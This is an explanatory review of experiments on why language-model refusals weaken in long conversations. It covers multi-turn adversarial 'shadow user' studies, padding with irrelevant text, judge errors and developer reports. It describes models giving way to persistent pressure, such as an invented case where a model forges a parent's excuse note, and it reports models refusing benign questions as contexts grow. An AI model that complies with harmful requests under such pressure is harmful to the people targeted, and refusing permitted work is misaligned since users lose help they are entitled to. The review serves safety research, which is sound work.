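# Experimental designs for diagnosing why refusals fail in long conversations

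## Three explanations for a refusal that fails late

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests likely to cause harm. They mostly check that training with a single request at the start of a conversation, but refusals are less reliable later on. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) set a persistent adversarial user on three open models, and the share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the first turn to 15–44% at a depth of 101 messages. That fall has at least three possible explanations, which require different fixes.

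In an invented case, a schoolboy opens a chat by asking for a note, in his mother's name, that excuses him from Thursday's swimming lesson. The model declines because the note would deceive the school. Over the next 28 turns (a turn being one message from him and one reply), they work on his history homework, a packing list and a short story about a girl who dodges sports day. The story includes an excuse note from the girl's mother, which the model writes. The boy also complains twice that the pool is freezing and that his mother would sign anyway. At turn 30 he repeats his first message word for word, and the model writes the note.

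In a refusal failure, the model refuses a request that comes alone at the start of a conversation but complies with the same request later, for example at turn 30. Because the wording is identical, any difference that isn't due to chance must come from the history, meaning all the user and assistant turns before the final request.

One explanation is fading recognition, in which the model no longer represents or judges the note as harmful by turn 30 and treats it like the packing list. Another is attention dilution, in which pages of other text draw attention away from the request, or from the safety instruction that covers it, whatever that text says. If so, thirty turns about crop rotation would have had the same effect. The third is in-context pressure, in which the content of the earlier turns causes the refusal to fail. The boy insisted, the story recast excuse notes as fiction, and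 the model had already written one.

### What the experiments measure

A chatbot generates each reply from the whole transcript, up to a maximum length called the context window, and keeps no separate record of turn 1. The four models tested in *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) had context windows of 128,000 to 2 million tokens (word fragments). Experimenters can easily cut, reorder or replace earlier turns, and the model then has only the edited transcript to work from.

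Attention weighs the parts of that text against each other. At each step the model divides a fixed total among the tokens it has processed so far, so a larger share for one passage leaves less for the rest. The shares depend on how well each token matches what the current step needs, and small differences in match make large differences in share. Suppose the sentence containing the request for the note has a weight of 3,000 and every word of homework has a weight of 1. Adding a thousand words of homework leaves the sentence with three quarters of the attention, whereas adding three near-copies of the sentence instead leaves it with one quarter.

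*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) reports the same imbalance in real models. The models had to retrieve a four-digit code that a long text stated once. With up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, a 1.5-billion-parameter model still answered at least 96% correctly. When Liu replaced the filler with statements in the same format as the code sentence, some of which gave the same item a different code, accuracy dropped to between 11% and 21%. These were small models on a synthetic lookup task with nothing to refuse, so the numbers don't apply to safety, though the mechanism might. It complicates the definition of dilution, because some kinds of text take far more attention than others.

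Dilution also differs from length. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026), which studies classifiers that screen chatbot traffic for unsafe content, defines dilution as a fall in the unsafe passage's share of the text. A document made up only of copies of the unsafe passage can therefore be any length without dilution.

As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called internal activations, for every token at every layer. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from those numbers, such as whether the request is harmful. Probes require access to the model's internals, so in practice researchers can use them only on open models or if they work for the model's developer.

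Experimenters also need a way to measure compliance. In *SoK*, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) formalise a multi-turn attack as an interaction between an attacker, the model under attack and a judge that scores the output against the attacker's objective. The judge is usually another language model or a trained classifier. Because chatbots choose their words partly at random, one changed answer is weak evidence, so experimenters repeat the conversation with many requests and over many runs. The compliance rate, which papers about attacks call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that the judge scores as granted.

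### Causes and failed steps

The three explanations are of different kinds, though people often list them as if they were the same kind. To refuse the note, the model has to recognize that the note is deceitful and then decline to write it. Fading recognition is a failure of the first step, but that description doesn't identify what in the conversation caused the failure. Dilution and pressure are causes in the context, and identifying either one doesn't establish which step failed.

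These explanations can therefore combine, and the swimming note allows four combinations. Dilution may leave the request with so little attention that the model never recognizes the deceit. Or the model may recognize the deceit, but the operator's standing instruction against helping with deception, now thousands of tokens back, has too little influence to produce a refusal. Pressure may weaken recognition, if the short story has led the model to treat excuse notes as harmless fiction. Or it may leave recognition intact, so that the model would still classify the note as deceitful but follows the precedent it set in the story instead of refusing.

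There is evidence that a model can recognize a request as harmful and still fail to refuse it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found distinct internal signals for harm and for refusal in three open models, and many of the harmful requests that one of those models accepted still registered internally as harmful. Some persuasion prompts did flip the harm signal, though, so a refusal may also fail because the model no longer recognizes the harm. Those results came from single prompts. For conversations, Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, report that harmful and benign dialogues become easier to distinguish from the model's activations as an attack proceeds. This counts against the view that recognition simply fades with time, but it doesn't establish that the model uses that information when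 it replies.

The distinction between the cause of a failure and the step that failed determines which experiment can answer which question. Experimenters can distinguish between causes by changing the input, for example by replacing the conversation history, and measuring whether the compliance rate changes. A change in the rate doesn't show whether the model registered the harm. To test which step failed, experimenters can ask the model whether the request is harmful (self-assessment) or use a probe. Neither method identifies a cause unless the experimenter also varies the input.

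Whether the model still recognizes harm also matters for repairs. If it does, a monitor that reads the harm signal could catch requests that the model is about to grant, and Zhao and colleagues built a detector on that principle. Such a monitor can't detect the harm once the model stops recognizing it.

### What each explanation predicts

The table applies five designs to the boy's conversation. Padding replaces the history with irrelevant text of the same length. Shuffling and paraphrasing change the earlier turns but not the final request. A fresh-context re-ask gives the same model the final request without the history. For self-assessment, the experimenter copies the conversation just before the model answers at turn 30, asks the test question in the copy, and then discards it, so the question cannot affect the original. An (=) marks a prediction shared by at least one other explanation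 in the same row.

| Design | Fading recognition | Attention dilution | In-context pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Open: depends on what weakens recognition | Complies | Refuses, as at turn 1 |
| Shuffling | Open: depends on what weakens recognition | Still complies (=) | Refuses more often if each turn builds on the last; still complies (=) if the turns merely add up |
| Paraphrasing | Still complies (=), unless plain words replace softened ones | Still complies (=) | Still complies (=) |
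| Fresh-context re-ask, same wording | Refuses (=) | Refuses (=) | Refuses (=) |
| Self-assessment: "Is this request harmful?" | "No" (=) | "No" (=) if the request lost attention; "yes" (=) if only the safety instruction did | "Yes" (=) if the history set a precedent; "no" (=) if it recast the request |

Padding is the only row that cleanly separates dilution from pressure, and it does so only if the model complies. If the model writes the note after thirty turns on crop rotation, pressure was not necessary. If it refuses, dilution is still possible, because crop rotation may be too unlike the request to compete with it for the model's attention. The excuse note in the short story is much more like what the boy wants, so it could draw attention away from his request, but it is also a precedent for granting it. The excuse note could therefore contribute to the failure in both ways, and replacing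 it with neutral padding removes both at once.

Shuffling has a similar weakness. In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the final request fixed but changed the order of the earlier scenes, and compliance dropped substantially. A plain dilution account does not predict this drop, because the text and its length stay the same. But reordering also changes each passage's distance from the end, which can matter by itself. Hadeliya and colleagues found that padding hurt performance more when placed after a task description than before it. The "still complies" entry in the dilution column is therefore an idealisation.

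All three explanations make the same prediction in the paraphrasing row, so this test can't distinguish between them. It is included to rule out a fourth possibility, that a particular string of words in the history triggers compliance regardless of meaning. If a faithful paraphrase restores the refusal, none of the three explanations is right in its simple form.

A refusal failure is by definition compliance with a request that the model refuses when it stands alone, so re-asking with identical wording in a fresh context should bring back the refusal. That result confirms only that the history matters. The design becomes informative when the request has drifted during the conversation. If the boy had ended by asking for "a short absence note for Mum to look over", the model might well have written it in a new chat too. The new wording would then explain the compliance, and there would be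 no refusal failure to diagnose.

Self-assessment comes closest to testing recognition directly, but each prediction in its row of the table is shared by another explanation. A "no" could mean either that the request was diluted or that the history recast it. The question also directs the model back to the request, which could restore the attention that dilution had removed. A "yes" in the discarded copy does not quite prove that the model recognized the harm while writing the note.

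### Two rivals to exclude first

If compliance does rise in a long conversation, an experimenter has to rule out two mundane explanations before any of the three discussed here is worth testing.

The first explanation is a general loss of competence. Long inputs may make a model worse at everything, from arithmetic to refusal. Hadeliya and colleagues tested this by adding up to 200,000 tokens of padding to harmful and benign tool-using tasks. With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's score on the benign tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. Over the same range, refusal rates rose for GPT-4.1-nano and fell for Grok 4 Fast. Grok's score of zero on the benign tasks shows it could no longer do the work at all, harmful or benign, so its lower refusal rate does not necessarily mean it complied more. Without the benign tasks, the drop in refusals would have looked like eroding safety.

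Researchers disagree about how much length alone harms performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports losses of 13.9% to 85% on maths, question answering and coding as inputs grew, even when the five models could retrieve everything they needed. The losses persisted when the experimenters masked the irrelevant tokens so that the models could not attend to them. Liu objects to the masking. In the code-lookup task, masking the filler reduced accuracy by 46 percentage points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same filler visible did not reduce it at all. The mask itself therefore seems to do harm, probably because it creates gaps in position that do not occur in training. But Liu's own data do not rule out harm from length. On multiple-choice exam questions, about 4,000 tokens of visible blank space reduced one model's accuracy from 59.1%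 to 36.0%.

Refusing a request is a different task from looking up a code or sitting an exam, so the results for those tasks may not apply to it. It is safer to measure competence in the same contexts as refusal. In the schoolboy's chat, that means also asking for an ordinary thank-you letter at turn 30. If the model writes the letter badly, its failure to refuse the forged note is weak evidence of a problem specific to safety.

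The other rival explanation is judge error. *SoK*'s three-way picture assumes that the judge can distinguish granted requests from refused ones, but recent audits cast doubt on this. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges with 6,642 human labels on the output of attacks and found many of them close to random guessing. The human labellers saw only responses that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, so the audit covers a difficult subset and misses plain refusals, which are presumably easier to judge. *JailMeter* (2026) ran eight evaluation methods on one dataset and found errors in both directions. One method caught only 26% of the successful attacks. Another caught 99%, but only 29% of the responses it flagged were real successes, because it tended to count any reply that sounded affirmative. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) concludes from single-turn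 tests with fairly small models that a reported success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

A judge with a constant error rate would be tolerable here, since the same bias would apply to both of the turns being compared, turn 1 and turn 30. An error rate that changes during the conversation would distort the comparison. Chen and colleagues measured how often Llama Guard 4, a widely used safety classifier, detected an unsafe passage inside neutral text. Its detection rate was 55.5% in texts of about 250 words and 7.3% in texts of about 32,000 words. A judge like that, given the whole conversation to read, would miss more failures as the conversation grew and make the model look steadier than it is. A judge that reacts to tone could make the opposite error, because late replies tend to be chattier and more accommodating, and it would count some harmless ones as compliance.

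Giving the judge only the request and the final reply removes the length problem but creates a smaller one when the reply can't be understood without earlier turns ("same as before, but for Thursday"). Human labels on a sample of early and late replies would show whether the judge's errors change over the conversation, provided the sample includes replies that the judge passed as safe.

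## A 101-turn study of falling refusal rates

Salmani and Lewis measured the steep drop by having one copy of a model play the assistant and a second copy play a user with a fixed harmful aim, whom they call the shadow user. The copies had the same weights and differed only in their roles and system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), so neither side had a more capable model. Salmani and Lewis tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. Each conversation opened with one of two fixed requests, either for medical advice that should come from a professional or for dangerous information about weapons. Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

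The study counts each of its 101 "turns" as a single message, starting at 0 with the opening request, so the assistant's replies fall on odd numbers. Depth 11 is the assistant's sixth reply, and depth 101 is its fifty-first.

For short conversations, Salmani and Lewis built complete trees. The assistant wrote two replies to the opening request, the shadow user wrote two follow-ups to each, and the branching continued to depth 11, which gives 2,048 distinct conversations per tree. They grew ten trees for each model and request. Each extra message doubles the number of conversations, so they studied long conversations with 2,500 unbranched runs per model and request. The conversations continued after an unsafe reply, and each rate below is the share of all replies at a given depth that Llama Guard labelled safe.

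| Model | Request | Reply 1 | Reply 6 (depth 11) | Reply 51 (depth 101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the fall happens early. Averaged over the six rows, the safe share drops 47 points between the first reply and the sixth, then another 19 points over the next 45 replies.

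Each starting value is based on only 20 first replies, two from each of ten trees. Gemma's 85%, for example, means 17 of its 20 replies were safe. The long experiment lists the same six starting values to two decimals, so Salmani and Lewis probably carried them over. A model whose first replies were safe only 86% of the time would still score 20 out of 20 about once in twenty attempts. That uncertainty is far too small to explain a fall to 44% or lower, but it makes the differences between starting values hard to interpret.

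The safe label also covers replies that drift into harmless generalities, so it does not always indicate a refusal. The later replies answer the shadow user's latest message, which may not repeat the opening request word for word. Salmani and Lewis did not check whether the models would refuse those later messages in a new chat, so some of the unsafe replies may not be refusal failures in the strict sense. The medical request is the less clear of the two, since plenty of medical information is harmless, and they acknowledge that another judge might label it differently.

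### A weaker assistant or a stronger adversary

A model also writes the user's messages, so the share of safe replies could fall because the assistant gets worse at resisting or because this shadow user gets better at pushing. To separate the two, Salmani and Lewis had Llama Guard label the shadow user's messages as well. Early on, it flagged many of those messages as unsafe, while most of the assistant's replies were safe. After a depth of 30 to 40, the safe share of user messages stayed near or above 50% for much of the conversation, while the assistant's was lower and still falling.

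If each reply depended only on the message just before it, milder messages should have brought safer replies. They didn't, which suggests that something earlier in the transcript matters. But this inference holds only if the messages labelled "safe" really were milder. Suppose the schoolboy already has his forged note and now writes, "Can you make it shorter and put Thursday's date on it?" Hardly any classifier would flag that message alone, yet the reply is another forged note. Salmani and Lewis also caution that a user may still pursue the harmful aim in messages labelled safe, through indirect wording, references to earlier text or innocent-looking follow-ups.

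The assistant's failures to refuse could themselves cause the trend in the user's messages. A user who is getting what he wants has no reason to restate the request, so his messages look safer once the assistant has started to comply. If so, the milder messages aren't independent evidence about why the refusals failed.

The judge could also bias the results. Llama Guard 4's weakness on long texts would hide late failures, but Salmani and Lewis raise the opposite worry, that a judge given the full conversation may label a late reply unsafe because of the adversarial text around it. They mention comparing full-context scoring with single-turn scoring but give no figures.

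### Why the curve fits all three explanations

In these conversations, the user's pressure and the assistant's concessions accumulate as the transcript gets longer, so the refusal-rate curve alone can't show which of these three factors contribute to the decline.

Attention dilution fits the early drop well. If all messages were equally long, the opening request would make up all of the conversation before the first reply, 9% of it before the sixth and 1% before the fifty-first. Most of that decline happens in the first few exchanges, as does most of the decline in safety. But the shadow user keeps returning to the harmful aim, so harmful content doesn't shrink as a share of the conversation the way it would over thirty turns on an unrelated topic. A safety instruction at the top of the transcript would still make up a smaller share as the conversation grew.

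In-context pressure is also consistent with the results. The shadow user is designed to apply pressure by persisting, and each unsafe reply sets a precedent for the next. If the model gives in at the second or third push in some conversations and keeps complying afterwards, refusal rates should drop early.

The data are equally compatible with fading recognition, because the study does not measure whether the models still recognised the harm. The drift towards innocent-looking messages could have made the harm harder to recognise, or the models could have recognised it throughout and complied anyway. Salmani and Lewis mention uneven attention over long contexts and a tendency to accommodate the user as possible mechanisms, but do not claim to have established either. They describe the result as a loss of safety under sustained persistence rather than an effect of the number of turns.

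### Failures per reply and failures per conversation

Long conversations also give a model more chances to fail. Suppose it grants a harmful request with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one failure in *n* tries is then

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 20, the result is 64%, even though the model is as reliable on the twentieth try as on the first. This calculation assumes that the tries are independent. If the 5% average arises because the model always grants one request in twenty and never grants the others, the share of requests granted at least once stays at 5% however often each is repeated.

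Salmani and Lewis report failures per reply, so having more chances to fail can't by itself explain their curve. If the failure probability *p* were constant, the share of safe replies would stay at its starting value. On the medical request, Gemma's unsafe share rose fourfold, from 15% at the first reply to 62% at the sixth. If the rate had stayed at 15% and replies were independent, 62% of conversations would also have contained at least one unsafe reply by the sixth. Someone who mistook the per-reply figure for a per-conversation one could therefore conclude that Gemma's refusals hadn't deteriorated.

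The share of safe replies can fall even if the chance of giving way stays constant, provided that failures tend to persist. A hypothetical model might start out safe and, at each new reply, have a 16% chance of switching from safe to unsafe and a 7% chance of switching back. Its sixth reply would be safe 49% of the time and its fifty-first 30% of the time, close to the study's averages of 49% and 31%. Two adjustable numbers can easily match two data points, so the fit is no evidence that real models behave this way. But it does show that those averages don't establish that resistance gradually weakens, because the first concession may be no more likely at reply 40 than at reply 2.

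The imaginary model's refusal rate would level off by about the fifteenth reply, but Salmani and Lewis describe a slow decline that continues much later. Fixed switching rates therefore don't seem to fully explain the decline. Salmani and Lewis recommend that future evaluations track the time to the first unsafe reply and recovery after partial compliance, which would measure the two switching rates directly.

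### Smaller declines in other studies

This distinction changes how to read a result that looks like support for erosion. In *SAGE*, Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues (2025) ran 6,300 conversations between seven models and a simulated user with varied personality traits. They capped each conversation at five, six or seven turns and counted it as a defect if GPT-4o judged at least one turn harmful. The defect rates were 5.7%, 6.7% and 7.9% respectively, from which they conclude that harm rises steadily with conversation length.

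A constant failure rate of about 1.2% per turn would give 5.7%, 6.8% and 7.9%. The aggregate rise therefore matches the formula's prediction without erosion, and Jindal and colleagues mention "more opportunities" as one possible reason. Model families varied around that prediction. GPT-4o's rate rose less than a constant rate implies, from 5.5% to 6.2%, while the rate for Microsoft's Phi-3 models rose more, from 6.6% to 11.5%. Phi-3 is the most likely case of real erosion in the data, since Jindal and colleagues observed that these models refused early in a conversation but not later.

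They also put the opening questions to the models as single prompts, which produced defects 3.4% of the time, against 6.7% for the conversations. The conversation rate is about double, but it is well below the roughly 19% expected from six independent tries at 3.4%. However, the turns were not independent repeats of the same question. The simulated user started mildly and became more direct towards the end, so the comparison can't rule out erosion within a conversation. It does show that whole conversations can have a higher failure rate even when the rate per turn is low.

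The other comparison comes from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for models that can use tools such as email or web search. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo et al., 2026) measured refusal rates in eight open models after a single exchange, and again when the models could work on a task over many steps. In the multi-step version, refusal rates were higher for four models and lower for the other four. The average change, ignoring direction, was 6 percentage points. The largest was an increase from 7.5% to 31.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, which was the worst of the eight at completing the tasks.

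GPT-OSS-20B appears in both this study and that of Salmani and Lewis. Here, its refusal rate on AgentHarm fell from 76% to 70%, while under Salmani and Lewis's shadow user, its rate of safe replies fell from 90–100% to 28–38%. Each AgentHarm "turn" is a tool call and its result, so the history grows without a user who keeps insisting. Insistence might explain the larger drop, but so might the differences in tasks, judges and conversation lengths.

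Rodríguez and colleagues call their comparison indicative rather than controlled, because the prompt format and the available tools changed along with the number of steps. They also count a multi-step run as a refusal if it ends in one, so a model that carried out two harmful steps and refused the third would count as refusing. This could hide part of a decline in refusal rates.

### What developers report about long conversations

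Developers have acknowledged the problem in their own products, though the figures they publish rarely allow a comparison between early and late replies. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that violates the safeguards. OpenAI gave no rates. A model's weights don't change during a chat, so "degrade" can only mean that the training has less effect on the replies, whatever the cause.

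Two later announcements did contain numbers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. That is much better than any result in the table above, but a single rate for long conversations can't measure a decline. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long single conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It gave no absolute rates, so the 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

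These 2026 tests also target a different failure, in which the model misses a risk that earlier messages reveal but the later request doesn't show by itself. To pass, the model has to use the history to become more cautious, whereas in a refusal failure the history makes it less cautious. A model could improve on one failure without improving on the other.

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, now cover multi-turn testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has separate sections on multi-turn attempts to get round refusals and on mental-health conversations with simulated adversarial users. According to the summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did better than its predecessor, Opus 5, in multi-turn tests on biological weapons, but worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. Comparing models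 this way shows which topics need work, but a model can do better than its predecessor in multi-turn tests and still have its safety decline by as much between the first reply and the last.

In these cards, Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, improved how both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests in single-turn and multi-turn tests. Standing instructions therefore still help after the first exchange. If dilution occurs, that benefit should shrink as the conversation grows. Testing this would require comparing results with and without the instructions at several conversation lengths.

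## Padding the context with irrelevant text

In the shadow-user conversations, the transcript grew while the user kept insisting, so either the length or the insistence could have weakened the refusals. Padding removes the insistence by keeping the harmful request fixed and surrounding it with unrelated text, so nobody pushes, reframes the request or sets a precedent. Hadeliya and colleagues did this with AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for tool-using models. Their main experiments added from 1,000 tokens up to 200,000, roughly the length of two novels.

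AgentHarm's public test set has 44 tasks in eight categories, such as fraud and disinformation, and uses simulated tools. Each task comes in four versions, with or without step-by-step instructions and with or without a hint about which tool to call first. Hadeliya and colleagues mostly used the version with both, to make sure that failures under padding weren't simply due to task difficulty. They measured the refusal rate, using a judge model, and a harm score from 0 to 1, using hand-written checks of how much of the task the model completed. The judge read the exchange without the padding, so any difficulty it had with long texts could not distort the refusal rates.

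### Four kinds of padding

Random padding is gibberish made of tokens drawn at random from a tokenizer's vocabulary. Non-relevant padding is continuous prose from fiction in five genres. Relevant padding consists of Wikipedia articles and textbook passages on topics related to the task, such as an article about propaganda for a disinformation task. Multi-task padding consists of other AgentHarm tasks, some harmful and some benign, with an instruction to complete only the main task.

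GPT-4.1-nano's harm score degraded least with fiction as padding, more with related articles, more still with random tokens, and most with other tasks. The result for other tasks fits Liu's finding that text in the same format as the target interferes with it most. But random tokens degraded the score more than fiction did, even though they look nothing like a task description. Pages of gibberish are rare in training data, so they may degrade performance for a separate reason. The main refusal results below all come from random padding, so they may partly reflect this effect.

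An earlier benchmark, *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), found less difference between gibberish and prose. It paired 400 risky instructions with random words, an unrelated document, or the document each instruction was written for, keeping the length the same. All four models tested, from the GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, gave the fewest safe responses with the related document and about equally many with random words and unrelated documents. The kind of text made little difference for the Llama models.

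That is some evidence for an effect of bulk in the Llama models, because adding documents had greatly reduced their safety. On the full benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B gave safe responses to 74.2% of the instructions alone but only 13.4% with their documents. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, because Lu and colleagues tested each instruction both before and after its document and counted it as safe only if both responses were. If the two responses were independent and each had a 74.2% chance of being safe, both would be safe 55% of the time, so the rule alone can't explain a fall to 13.4%. Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 89.9% to 77.7%, but the same calculation predicts a fall to 81%, so most of its apparent decline could be an artefact of the scoring.

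### Before or after the request

Hadeliya and colleagues also test two positions for the padding. In the "before" position, it sits between the system prompt and the task description. They compare this to a context window filled with past interactions. In the "after" position, it follows the task description, which they compare to a user adding information to a task already given.

Padding placed "before" the request matches a late request in a long conversation, where the history comes first. The main refusal curves, though, use padding placed "after" the request, which puts up to 200,000 tokens between the request and the model's first action. In an ordinary chat, that gap is close to zero.

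The position of the padding also determines which text ends up far from the reply. Padding before the request separates only the system prompt from the reply, while padding after the request separates both. If distance matters, the main curves probably overstate how much an ordinary long chat would weaken the model's understanding of the request itself.

For GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, harm scores fell more slowly when random padding came before the task. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that attention handles very distant tokens poorly because such gaps are uncommon in training. But a harm score can stay high because the model remains competent or because it refuses less, and they compared padding positions on harm scores but not on refusal rates. It is therefore still unclear how padding before the task changes refusals, although that arrangement is the most like the schoolboy's chat.

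### Results for four models

The table gives the results for random padding placed after the task, ranging from no padding to 200,000 tokens or the model's limit, whichever was lower.

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on benign tasks | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | About 5%, rising to about 40% | 80%, falling to 40% | Falls to about a third |
| Grok 4 Fast | About 80%, falling to about 10% or about 40% | Falls to zero | Drops sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens |
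| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Slightly lower up to 50,000 tokens, then a jump near the window's limit | Falls by 10 points | Rises up to 50,000 tokens, then returns to about its starting level |
| GPT-5 | Very high throughout | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested beyond | Low from the start, slightly lower with padding |

Grok 4 Fast has two entries because Hadeliya and colleagues report two different refusal rates for it at 200,000 tokens. They give about 10% in the abstract, but in the results section they describe the rate as half its initial value, which would be about 40%. The refusal rate falls either way, but by very different amounts.

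GPT-4.1-nano went from refusing about two of the 44 tasks to refusing about eighteen. Hadeliya and colleagues ran every condition at least three times, which reduces the noise from random word choice but doesn't add new tasks. GPT-5 tends to offer a harmless alternative instead of a flat refusal. The small judge model missed those replies, so the team switched to a larger judge with stricter instructions for GPT-5. Its refusal rate is therefore not strictly comparable with the others.

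### What the benign tasks reveal

Every harmful task in AgentHarm has a harmless counterpart that needs similar tool use, so running both with the same padding controls for competence.

More frequent refusals and reduced ability seem to have contributed to a similar degree to the threefold drop in GPT-4.1-nano's harm score that Hadeliya and colleagues report. The share of harmful tasks that the model did not refuse fell from 95% to 60%, which alone would cut the score to 63% of its starting value. Its score on benign tasks halved. Multiplying the two effects gives 32%, close to the reported drop. This calculation is rough because a refused task can still earn credit for completed steps, and some of the lost benign score may itself come from refusals.

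A refusal curve can also be misleading. The same model refused less often with 800,000 tokens of padding than with 200,000, but its ability had declined further, so the drop in refusals is weak evidence that its safety eroded.

Grok 4 Fast's score of zero on benign tasks already cast doubt on what its drop in refusals meant, and its score on harmful tasks adds to that doubt. The share of harmful tasks that it didn't refuse rose from about 20% to somewhere between 60% and 90%. If it had stayed as competent, its score on those tasks should have risen to three to four and a half times its earlier level, but that score collapsed too.

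Grok's refusals began to decline after about 5,000 tokens of padding, but the collapse came only beyond 50,000. The range in between is more informative than the end point because the model could still do the benign tasks. Its harm score stayed near the unpadded level in that range, so the drop in refusals did not clearly lead to more completed harmful tasks.

DeepSeek-V3.1 is the closest example of padding alone causing refusals to fail. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, it refused slightly less often and its harm score rose. Even at the longest padding, its benign score had dropped by only 10 points. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that the dip in refusals could explain the rise in the harm score. If so, irrelevant text led to some harmful behaviour in a model that could still do benign tasks, but the effect was small and reversed near the limit of the context window.

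### Refusals with nothing to refuse

A model that refuses more often under padding is not necessarily safer. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggers some of these refusals, and they note that models such as Grok may refuse even benign tasks. The companies that host the models may also apply their own filters, whose effects an outside experimenter can't distinguish from the model's behaviour.

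A test with harmless questions supports that suspicion. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) filled the context with entries from an invented encyclopaedia and asked questions that contained a false premise, such as a wrong date for the founding of a guild. The proper response is to correct the mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5 never declined to answer with 2,000 tokens of entries, but it declined 70% of the time at 64,000 tokens and 90% at 128,000. All five models in the study declined more often at their longest length than at their shortest. The rise also appeared in a set of questions that Eliav repeated at every length, so harder questions at greater lengths don't explain it.

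At 64,000 tokens, all five models still answered at least 98% of ordinary factual questions about the encyclopaedia correctly, even though Haiku declined most of the false-premise questions at that length. A control that measures only ability would have missed the change. Padding experiments also need to report how often the model refuses benign tasks, because if refusals of harmful and benign requests rise together, the cause is probably general caution or confusion.

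In AgentHarm, a model may call a tool or two before it refuses, and a count of refusals doesn't distinguish these delayed refusals from immediate ones. Delayed refusals were a small share of the total, but for Grok 4 Fast the share grew with padding. Hadeliya and colleagues read this as a sign that long contexts weaken the early detection of harm, which would be a form of fading recognition. They also offer a more ordinary explanation, that the opening steps of a harmful task, such as a web search, can look harmless in themselves, and the model may refuse only when it reaches the step that does the damage.

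### A hundred rounds of harmless dialogue

Users don't normally start a chat by pasting in 100,000 tokens of gibberish. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) used dialogue as the added text and tested seven models. They had each model hold conversations of 102 rounds, where a round is one user message and one reply. They then cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from no history to the full dialogue, and asked the model the same test questions at the end of each piece.

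The test questions came from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes unsafe questions with safe ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python script. The safe questions provide a benign control for refusals, which an ability score can't provide. The judge's refusal labels matched a human's in 98% of a sample of 50.

This padding resembles the schoolboy's chat more closely than fiction or random tokens do. It has the alternating turns of a real conversation, and the model wrote half of it. The test question comes last, as a late request would. The full dialogues ran to between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, depending on the model, and stayed well within the context windows. If anything, they are too long, since Luz de Araujo and colleagues note that over 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot logs, are shorter.

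The study mainly tested whether models stay in character, so the system prompt assigned each model one of eight fictional personas, such as a vampire or a clueless office manager. A version without a persona served as the baseline. Half of the dialogues were interviews about the character's life, and the other half used everyday requests from real users, such as asking for a shortbread recipe or a travel plan.

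At the start, models with personas answered more of the unsafe questions than the plain models did, and they also refused more of the safe ones. After some dialogue, their refusals of unsafe questions rose above the starting level and stayed above it at every length tested, matching or exceeding those of the plain models. This is the opposite of what the shadow-user study found.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the accumulating dialogue dilutes the persona description, so the model drifts back to its default behaviour. If so, dilution made the models safer because the persona description had been undermining their refusals. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) reports the opposite effect across 12 models. Compliance with prohibitions in a system prompt fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16. Diluting standing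 instructions can therefore make a model more or less safe, depending on whether those instructions protected the user or interfered with safety.

Gamage's comparison also bears on general degradation, because compliance with instructions to do something, as opposed to avoiding something, stayed at 100% over the same turns. A uniform loss of competence would not predict that. But Gamage's explanation makes positive instructions a weak control. The results of following them appear in the model's earlier replies, so the model can continue the pattern without using the instruction, whereas obeying a prohibition leaves no such pattern to copy.

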